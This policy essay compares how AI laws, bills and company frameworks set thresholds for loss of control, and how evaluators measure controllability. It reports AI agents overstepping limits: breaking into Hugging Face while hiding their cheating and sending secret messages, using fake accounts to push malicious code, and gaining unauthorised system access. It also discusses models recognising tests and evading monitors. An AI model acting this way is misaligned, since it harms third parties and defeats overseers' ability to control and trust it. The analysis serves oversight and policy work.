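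Under the draft, the international body would test models trained below the ban's thresholds to check whether the thresholds were still low enough. The body's head could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

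## How laws and bills write the threshold

A law on advanced AI has to specify which developers it covers and what triggers each duty. The main laws now in force determine coverage largely by the amount of compute used in training. Covered developers then have to assess loss of control as a risk or report it as an incident. Several American bills would make what is allowed depend more on whether humans keep control of a system, or on whether it has an ability that threatens that control.

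### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, included a compute figure and also addressed human control of AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

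There was no accepted test for whether a model could evade human control, so the order based its reporting requirement on the amount of computation used in training. Until officials worked out better criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. They also had to report their training plans, so the government could learn of a model before it was trained.

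Concern about models evading control was therefore a reason for the rule, but the amount of compute determined whether it applied. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state laws still use its figure of 10²⁶.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is based on capability, but it compares models with one another rather than with people, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

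The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training compute is "greater than 10²⁵" floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it, and can change the figure without a new act of parliament. These powers partly protect the EU against compute thresholds going out of date.

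Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The articles that impose these duties don't mention loss of control, and an introductory recital refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to always assess four risks: loss of control, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also describe levels of risk in advance, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

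Signatories also promise to develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of the rules in force, this comes closest to a threshold based on assurance of control, because a company that isn't satisfied that the risks are acceptable is supposed to stop. But each company judges its own model. The Code is also voluntary, and a developer that refuses to sign can try to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

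The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

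California's definition of "catastrophic risk" combines a test of impact with a test of control. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that evaded control but did little damage would not meet the definition, nor would one that caused a stock market crash while under its user's control.

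The law also covers models that a company never releases. A large developer must assess the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, and must send the state a summary of such assessments, normally every three months. The company with the sealed laboratory would have these duties if it were large enough and had used enough compute.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control, but the injury requirement matters more than a definition would. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would not qualify under this clause, regardless of how much control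 OpenAI had lost over its agents.

Another clause might cover the breach. It applies when a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating, and the company was testing their ability to hack, not to deceive. The dispute would be over whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This clause is more useful as a warning than the other because it can apply before anyone is hurt.

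An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and dropped the shutdown requirement.

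### New York

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar direction. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been injured.

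Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that rewrote it largely in California's terms and removed the ban on release. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to developers above the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

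In both California and New York, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million.

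### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill with the very broad list of loss-of-control scenarios, also uses a compute threshold. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although the energy secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

Developers would have to submit these systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would test for loss of control, one kind of "adverse AI incident". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists others, including threats to critical infrastructure, major harm to labour markets, and "scheming behavior" such as hiding a system's true capabilities from its operators.

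The bill's broad wording is tolerable because it applies only above a compute threshold and its main consequence is that officials collect more evidence. A chatbot that wrote too many words would matter only if its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the incident would inform a testing programme rather than make the chatbot illegal.

The bill is meant to prepare the government for superintelligence. According to LegisLetter, it defines this as AI that can operate for long periods without people, match or exceed them in most cognitive domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The programme would have to help Congress judge whether systems might reach this point or "exceed human oversight or operational control", in the words of the bill text on Congress.wiki. It would also draw up options for the government, which could include nationalising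 AI development. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

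Loss of control is the sponsors' main reason for the bill. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". The announcement discusses the July breach at length, including the agents' secret messages to one another. Sanders' office also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would pause or stop development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word.

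A system meets the definition of superintelligence if it passes either a human-performance test or a disempowerment test, whether or not people can control it. The sponsors' wording appears to have changed between the announcement on 3 September and the release of the bill on 23 September. The left-hand column below comes from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement. The right-hand column follows the description of the bill in Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

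| Test | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds human cognitive ability |
| Disempowerment | Able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

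The summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities, almost the same phrase that Biden's order used for dual-use models. This wording prevents a developer from avoiding the ban by removing one ability that a customer could quickly restore.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough. They include:

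- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' first announcement also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability the law would ban.

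No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, even inside a company, so merely keeping the model in a locked building would break the law. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A developer that knew its last model had one of the traits and started training a stronger one would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't seen the risk.

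### Does the ban reach AGI?

The human-performance test in the September summary describes AGI, a much lower bar than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Someone who supported a ban on superintelligence because of the name would have been supporting a ban on much less capable AI.

The test could also have covered existing models, because it didn't specify which humans to compare a system with, how many domains make a "broad range", or whether a serious weakness would disqualify a system. A court that read it as loosely as the weakest definition in Aguilera Briones's comparison could have applied the ban to models from 2025, while a stricter court could have found that no existing system qualified.

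Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, objected on the day the Sanders-Casar proposal was announced that it was naive about the complexities of benchmarking (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He thought authoritarians could manipulate the rules. This is a good objection, because a government that controlled the choice of tests could ban a rival's model and spare an ally's.

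This part of the criticism is weaker if the bill requires a system to exceed human ability rather than match it, because a system exactly as good as people at everything would no longer count as superintelligent. It still matters a great deal which people the system is compared with, since a model that beats the average adult in most domains may be far behind the best specialist in each of them.

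The disempowerment test is much narrower and closer to the sponsors' reason for acting. It applies to what a system is able to do, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But like the similar definition in MIRI's draft treaty, it describes an ability nobody can safely test. MIRI's draft uses a compute limit instead, while Sanders and Casar would ban the precursors, which are easier to observe.

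### Does the ban reach existing models?

The precursors are also the part of the ban that most clearly covers models companies already have. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, both of which are listed traits.

Evidence about AI research supports part of this criticism. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

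Whether this amounts to "the capacity to automate" research depends on how a court reads "the process". Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's chart, distinguishes automating tasks from automating a whole process, and both from faster progress. He notes that the chart's highest level of automation was still at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. If "automate" means running the entire process without people, current models don't have the trait. Reason reads the word more broadly and thinks it plainly covers current models.

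The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", doesn't require full automation. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court might well decide that doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. It would also have to decide how much of the doubling one model caused, since a company uses many models and its researchers also improve their methods.

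The other traits cover more systems. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could get round restrictions and break into another company's computers. Deception is broader still, because almost any language model can write a convincing lie on request, and a poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs. Unless the ban is limited to deception that the developer didn't intend, or deception about something important, it could cover systems with no prospect of becoming superintelligent.

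The bill is meant to stop companies from possessing dangerous systems as well as selling them. This weakens an argument developers could make, that a model with good safeguards doesn't display a dangerous trait. If the model refuses every request to help with a weapon, the public can't use that ability, but someone who removes the safeguards may still be able to.

Critics are therefore right that the bill would ban existing models. Its supporters need not see this as a mistake, since the sponsors cite the behaviour of existing models as the reason for a ban. But the traits it lists don't separate dangerous models from weak ones. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, but a small model used in drug research might have one of the listed traits, the ability to modify its own functions. The bill would match Casar's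 description better if the list applied only to systems above a certain level of general capability or compute.

### What the critics want instead

Some opponents reject any ban of this kind. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called it a "profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. This objection is about the benefits a ban would block, so it would apply even to a perfectly drafted ban.

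Marcus is closer to the sponsors, and could accept a pause of several years. He objects to a permanent American ban on all research into superhuman AI, which only another act of Congress could lift and which he thinks would leave the United States behind. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but the domestic ban could take effect without one. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

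Marcus recommends replacing the ban with wording by Anthony Aguirre. Under it, developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Work could continue on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy.

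This wording makes control part of the legal test. Aguirre's definition would allow a superintelligence if its developer could prove that it was obedient, while the Sanders–Casar definition would ban even one that obeyed every order. Aguirre's wording also gives companies a reason to invest in control, because better evidence would let them build more. However, the regulator would have to decide what "high assurance" and "sufficient" mean. If nobody can yet produce evidence that meets those standards for the most capable systems, the effect would be close to a ban, though the regulator could lift it without going back to Congress.

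In November Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, but Reason found that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

Narayanan considers AI that improves itself in a closed loop a more important and practical target for regulation than compute, superintelligence or harm. He argues that people can stay in control without supervising every task, as long as the overall process has enough points at which they can check it. Control is at risk when AI improves itself in a closed loop without those points.

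A law could ban a practice instead of an ability. A company could keep a model that could improve its successor, as long as people reviewed the model's work at specified stages. Inspectors could check the company's records for these reviews without having to determine what the model could do. But an employee who approves 500 changes a day has probably not understood many of them, so a company could easily satisfy a law that only counted approvals without giving people any real control.

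### Three plans for a federal regulator

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. The news outlet Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

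All three leave more to the regulator's judgment than the Sanders–Casar bill does. A list of banned traits applies as soon as the law takes effect, but a power to block dangerous models blocks nothing until an official decides that a particular model is dangerous. The regulator can consider abilities that Congress did not foresee, but it can also choose not to act.

The three differ mainly in what a developer has to do before the regulator objects. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company would mostly be free to proceed unless the government blocked it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator were slow or undecided, a company could therefore release its model under FRONTIER but would have to wait under MONITOR.

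Requiring approval before release doesn't prevent a loss of control inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when nobody was proposing to release the model that carried out most of the breach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is better suited to that problem because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei asked developers to accept.

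The SAFE AI draft also has a rule that depends on an event. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule against OpenAI without having to show that the agents were superintelligent or that OpenAI could never have regained control. The rule needs no definition of AGI, but it requires a court to decide what a developer intended. It can deter carelessness beforehand and compensate victims afterwards, but only if someone is left to sue.

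Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Regulators would then start out overseeing models much more capable than the ones legislators had in mind.

### The British proposal

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI backs a proposal to ban developing superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who presents the ban as a matter of national security and sovereignty, and reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

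A ban on development would apply earlier than a rule about release, but someone would have to recognise a superintelligence while a company was still building it. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would deal with this by banning precursors as well as superintelligence. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI and systems that can break out of their environment. The Sanders–Casar list is similar, but the ability to break out is more closely connected to control than the ability to deceive.

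A British ban would bind few of the leading AI companies unless other countries adopted it too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The proposal's main effect may be as a model for other legislatures, so its wording is important because countries that copy the definition would also copy any mistakes in it.

### What each text uses as its trigger

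The table below puts the texts side by side. "Timing" means the stage at which the main duties apply.

| Text | Trigger | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results | From planning onwards |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control under the Code | Development, release and after incidents |
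| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Before release, during internal use and after incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | From January 2027, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal testing | Before deployment |
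| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level or greater ability, ability to disempower humanity, or one precursor | Don't develop, possess, fund or deploy | From development onwards |
| FRONTIER Act | Government finds a model dangerous | Comply if the government blocks it | When the government acts |
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model is ready for release | Get approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government finds a danger, or a model acts against a third party in an unintended way | Admit evaluators, accept limits, pay for harm | Mostly 18 months after passage |
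| British proposal | Superintelligence | Don't develop it | During development |

Rules that apply earlier tend to measure control less directly. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so the executive order could cover a planned model, but the estimate doesn't show whether people will be able to stop that model. California's reporting rule explicitly mentions loss of control but applies only after someone has died or been injured. The Sanders–Casar bill is meant to apply early, using evidence more closely related to the danger, but it also covers many systems that people can control.

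None of the laws in force lets a government forbid a model solely because its developer has failed to show that people can control it. Under the EU's Code, companies judge for themselves whether their models can be controlled. California considered requiring a working shutdown and New York considered banning unreasonably risky releases, but both ended up with laws based mainly on disclosure. One reason is political, since publishing a plan costs a company much less than halting a model. The other is practical. A court can check a compute figure or a missed deadline, but if a law made control a condition of training, someone would first have to decide what evidence of control was good enough.

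## What developers and evaluators measure under each definition

A regulator that asked today for evidence that humans control an AI system would get test results, incident reports and long written arguments, mostly from developers. People who define the threshold differently collect different evidence, so they notice different problems.

### What each definition leads people to watch

People who define the threshold by capability measure how well models do on tasks. METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) includes evidence from eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. METR also considers "noteworthy absences of evidence". An example might be a job that nobody has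 shown an AI doing, although many companies would pay for it.

Once models solve nearly everything in a test, the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As this happens, outside evaluators depend more on developers' accounts of their own models. For example, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests itself.

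People who define the threshold by economic impact track output, employment and the share of firms that use AI. These figures appear late and cover whole economies, so they don't show what any one model has done.

Loss of control is harder to watch for because it depends on both the model and its overseers. To test for deception, evaluators put a model in a situation where lying or cheating would help it and record what it does. To test for evaluation awareness, they check whether the model can tell that it is being tested and whether it then behaves differently. They also study incidents outside such tests. METR plots these by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how deceptive it was. An agent that broke out of a sandbox and immediately reported it would score high for overreach and low for deceptiveness.

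Many of these incidents happen inside AI companies, where agents often have more access and fewer safeguards than the public versions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Researchers don't yet understand which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues would rather examine an AI system's circumstances: where an organisation uses it, what it could affect from there and what it has permission to do. An agent that keeps a company's accounts, for example, may need to read the ledger but not to transfer money. An auditor can check these permissions without knowing the model's intentions. But the list of permissions is incomplete if the agent can hack its way to more, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might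 also manipulate people into granting extra access.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and a company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. In these policies, the threshold for loss of control can be a capability, a tendency in the model's behaviour or a missing safeguard.

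Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it can discover and use details of its situation, and get around basic oversight, so well that without further safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google doesn't have to show that the model would do this.

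Crossing this level has fairly mild consequences. Google has to assess the risk periodically, including from its own high-risk uses of the model, and add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. It must find the risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before training it further.

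Two higher levels concern AI research. A model reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. It reaches the "acceleration" level once it has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The acceleration level is an impact definition applied to AI research, although Google calls it a capability level, and it has the usual weakness of being met only after the effect has occurred. Google tries to compensate with alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches either level.

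At either level, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It also recommends much stronger protection against theft of the weights. But it may accept weaker protection if its security at least matches that of other companies' comparable models, so poor security across the industry could lower the standard. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

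Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets "high" and "critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development too. The framework lists the abilities most directly related to control, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do, copy itself or undermine safeguards, only as subjects for research and sets no thresholds for them.

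The critical level has already affected development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported on 14 August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra after internal tests showed great progress in coding and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity but still planned a wide release. On 18 August the company announced a broader slowdown while it overhauled its research and training systems. A later issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) described this as a response to the breach of Hugging Face, so an incident prompted it rather than a test result.

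Anthropic uses a capability threshold for automated AI research, with an earlier threshold as a warning. It judges the overall risk from misalignment based on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how good its safeguards are. It publishes the reasoning in periodic risk reports.

Anthropic once treated a lack of assurance about risk as a reason to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when it can't give enough assurance. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's separate supplementary framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. His defence has some merit, since a company that stops alone may fall behind, but the changes leave Anthropic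 free to continue even when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

Meta's approach comes closest to a threshold based on a missing safeguard. According to Chin and colleagues, its 2026 framework concentrates on ways Meta could lose its ability to understand and oversee its systems. Its examples of capabilities that could contribute to this include doing AI research autonomously, recognising evaluations, and noticing monitors and behaving differently around them. These capabilities are warning signs that Meta's oversight may no longer work.

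Chin and colleagues report that Elon Musk's company xAI, in its 2025 framework, treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk, alongside malicious use, and measures its models' tendencies toward deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In August 2025 xAI required a model to lie less than half the time on a public test of honesty under pressure before it could be released. Outsiders can check this number, but the limit is very lenient. The rate of lying is also a poor measure of danger, since a weak model that lies constantly may be harmless and a very capable one might lie only when the stakes are high.

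| Company | What it examines for loss of control | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Capability, combined with a missing safeguard |
| OpenAI | Hacking and self-improvement, among other abilities | Capability |
| Anthropic | Abilities, tendencies and safeguards together | Overall judgment of risk |
| Meta | Its own ability to understand and oversee its systems | Missing safeguard, with capabilities as warning signs |
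| xAI | Deception and sycophancy | Tendency |

A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. For example, a model that was extremely good at hacking but never lied would reach OpenAI's critical level and still pass xAI's honesty test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to show that a company's models are under control. It covers models up to 15 July, including one slightly more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

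Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities they could use covertly, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It also considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across most situations without anyone having noticed. If one were, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

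A safety assurance that rests on limited capability has to be renewed as models improve, and the time horizons METR measures have been doubling every few months. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the overall risk is 0.4%, assuming these chances are independent. Once the model is certainly capable enough, the risk rises to 4%, although its behaviour and the safeguards have not changed.

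Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect any higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its argument, that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that these abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

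The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. These conditions make METR's criticism more credible than its agreement, because a company with a veto has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

METR had more access when it reviewed the report's section on AI research, but it still couldn't determine whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this risk either.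 Capability thresholds can therefore also depend on judgment, at least for something as broad as research.

### Can anyone measure controllability yet?

Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science is too immature to offer settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether they have trained their models to behave well or only to do well on the benchmarks. She worries that people are discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims before the companies have made any claims precise enough to verify.

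Evaluators can measure some behaviour. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

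Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Either could produce the same scores, but only better training would give people more control.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. But if misaligned models usually recognise the tests, so that the tests catch only 10% of them, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%. To interpret the result, the evaluator needs to know how often the tests catch a misaligned model that is trying to pass them, and nobody has been able to establish this for the most capable models.

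Evidence from real incidents depends on someone finding them, though it might seem more reliable than evidence from tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The search was impressive, but its value depends partly on how far Claude can be trusted to report on its own behaviour.

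The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had judged the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it does show that a model can have a clean record because nobody has looked in the right place.

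People also disagree about how to interpret an incident. In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Calvin points out that Anthropic wrote to Congress that this error, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later walked the letter back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these cases and the AISI incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems, Claude's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

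Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This weakens the evidence about monitoring, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor. He also lists a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

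Developers can already measure some parts of controllability. A company can time how long its staff take to shut down an agent, count how much planted misbehaviour a monitor catches and list what each agent has permission to do. These figures describe oversight under known conditions. Anyone who concludes from them that people can control a model must also argue that it will behave similarly when it is more capable, has more access and believes that nobody is watching. Engineers also rely on arguments when they certify a bridge, but a model, unlike steel, may behave better when it is being inspected.

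### GPT-6 Astra under the three definitions

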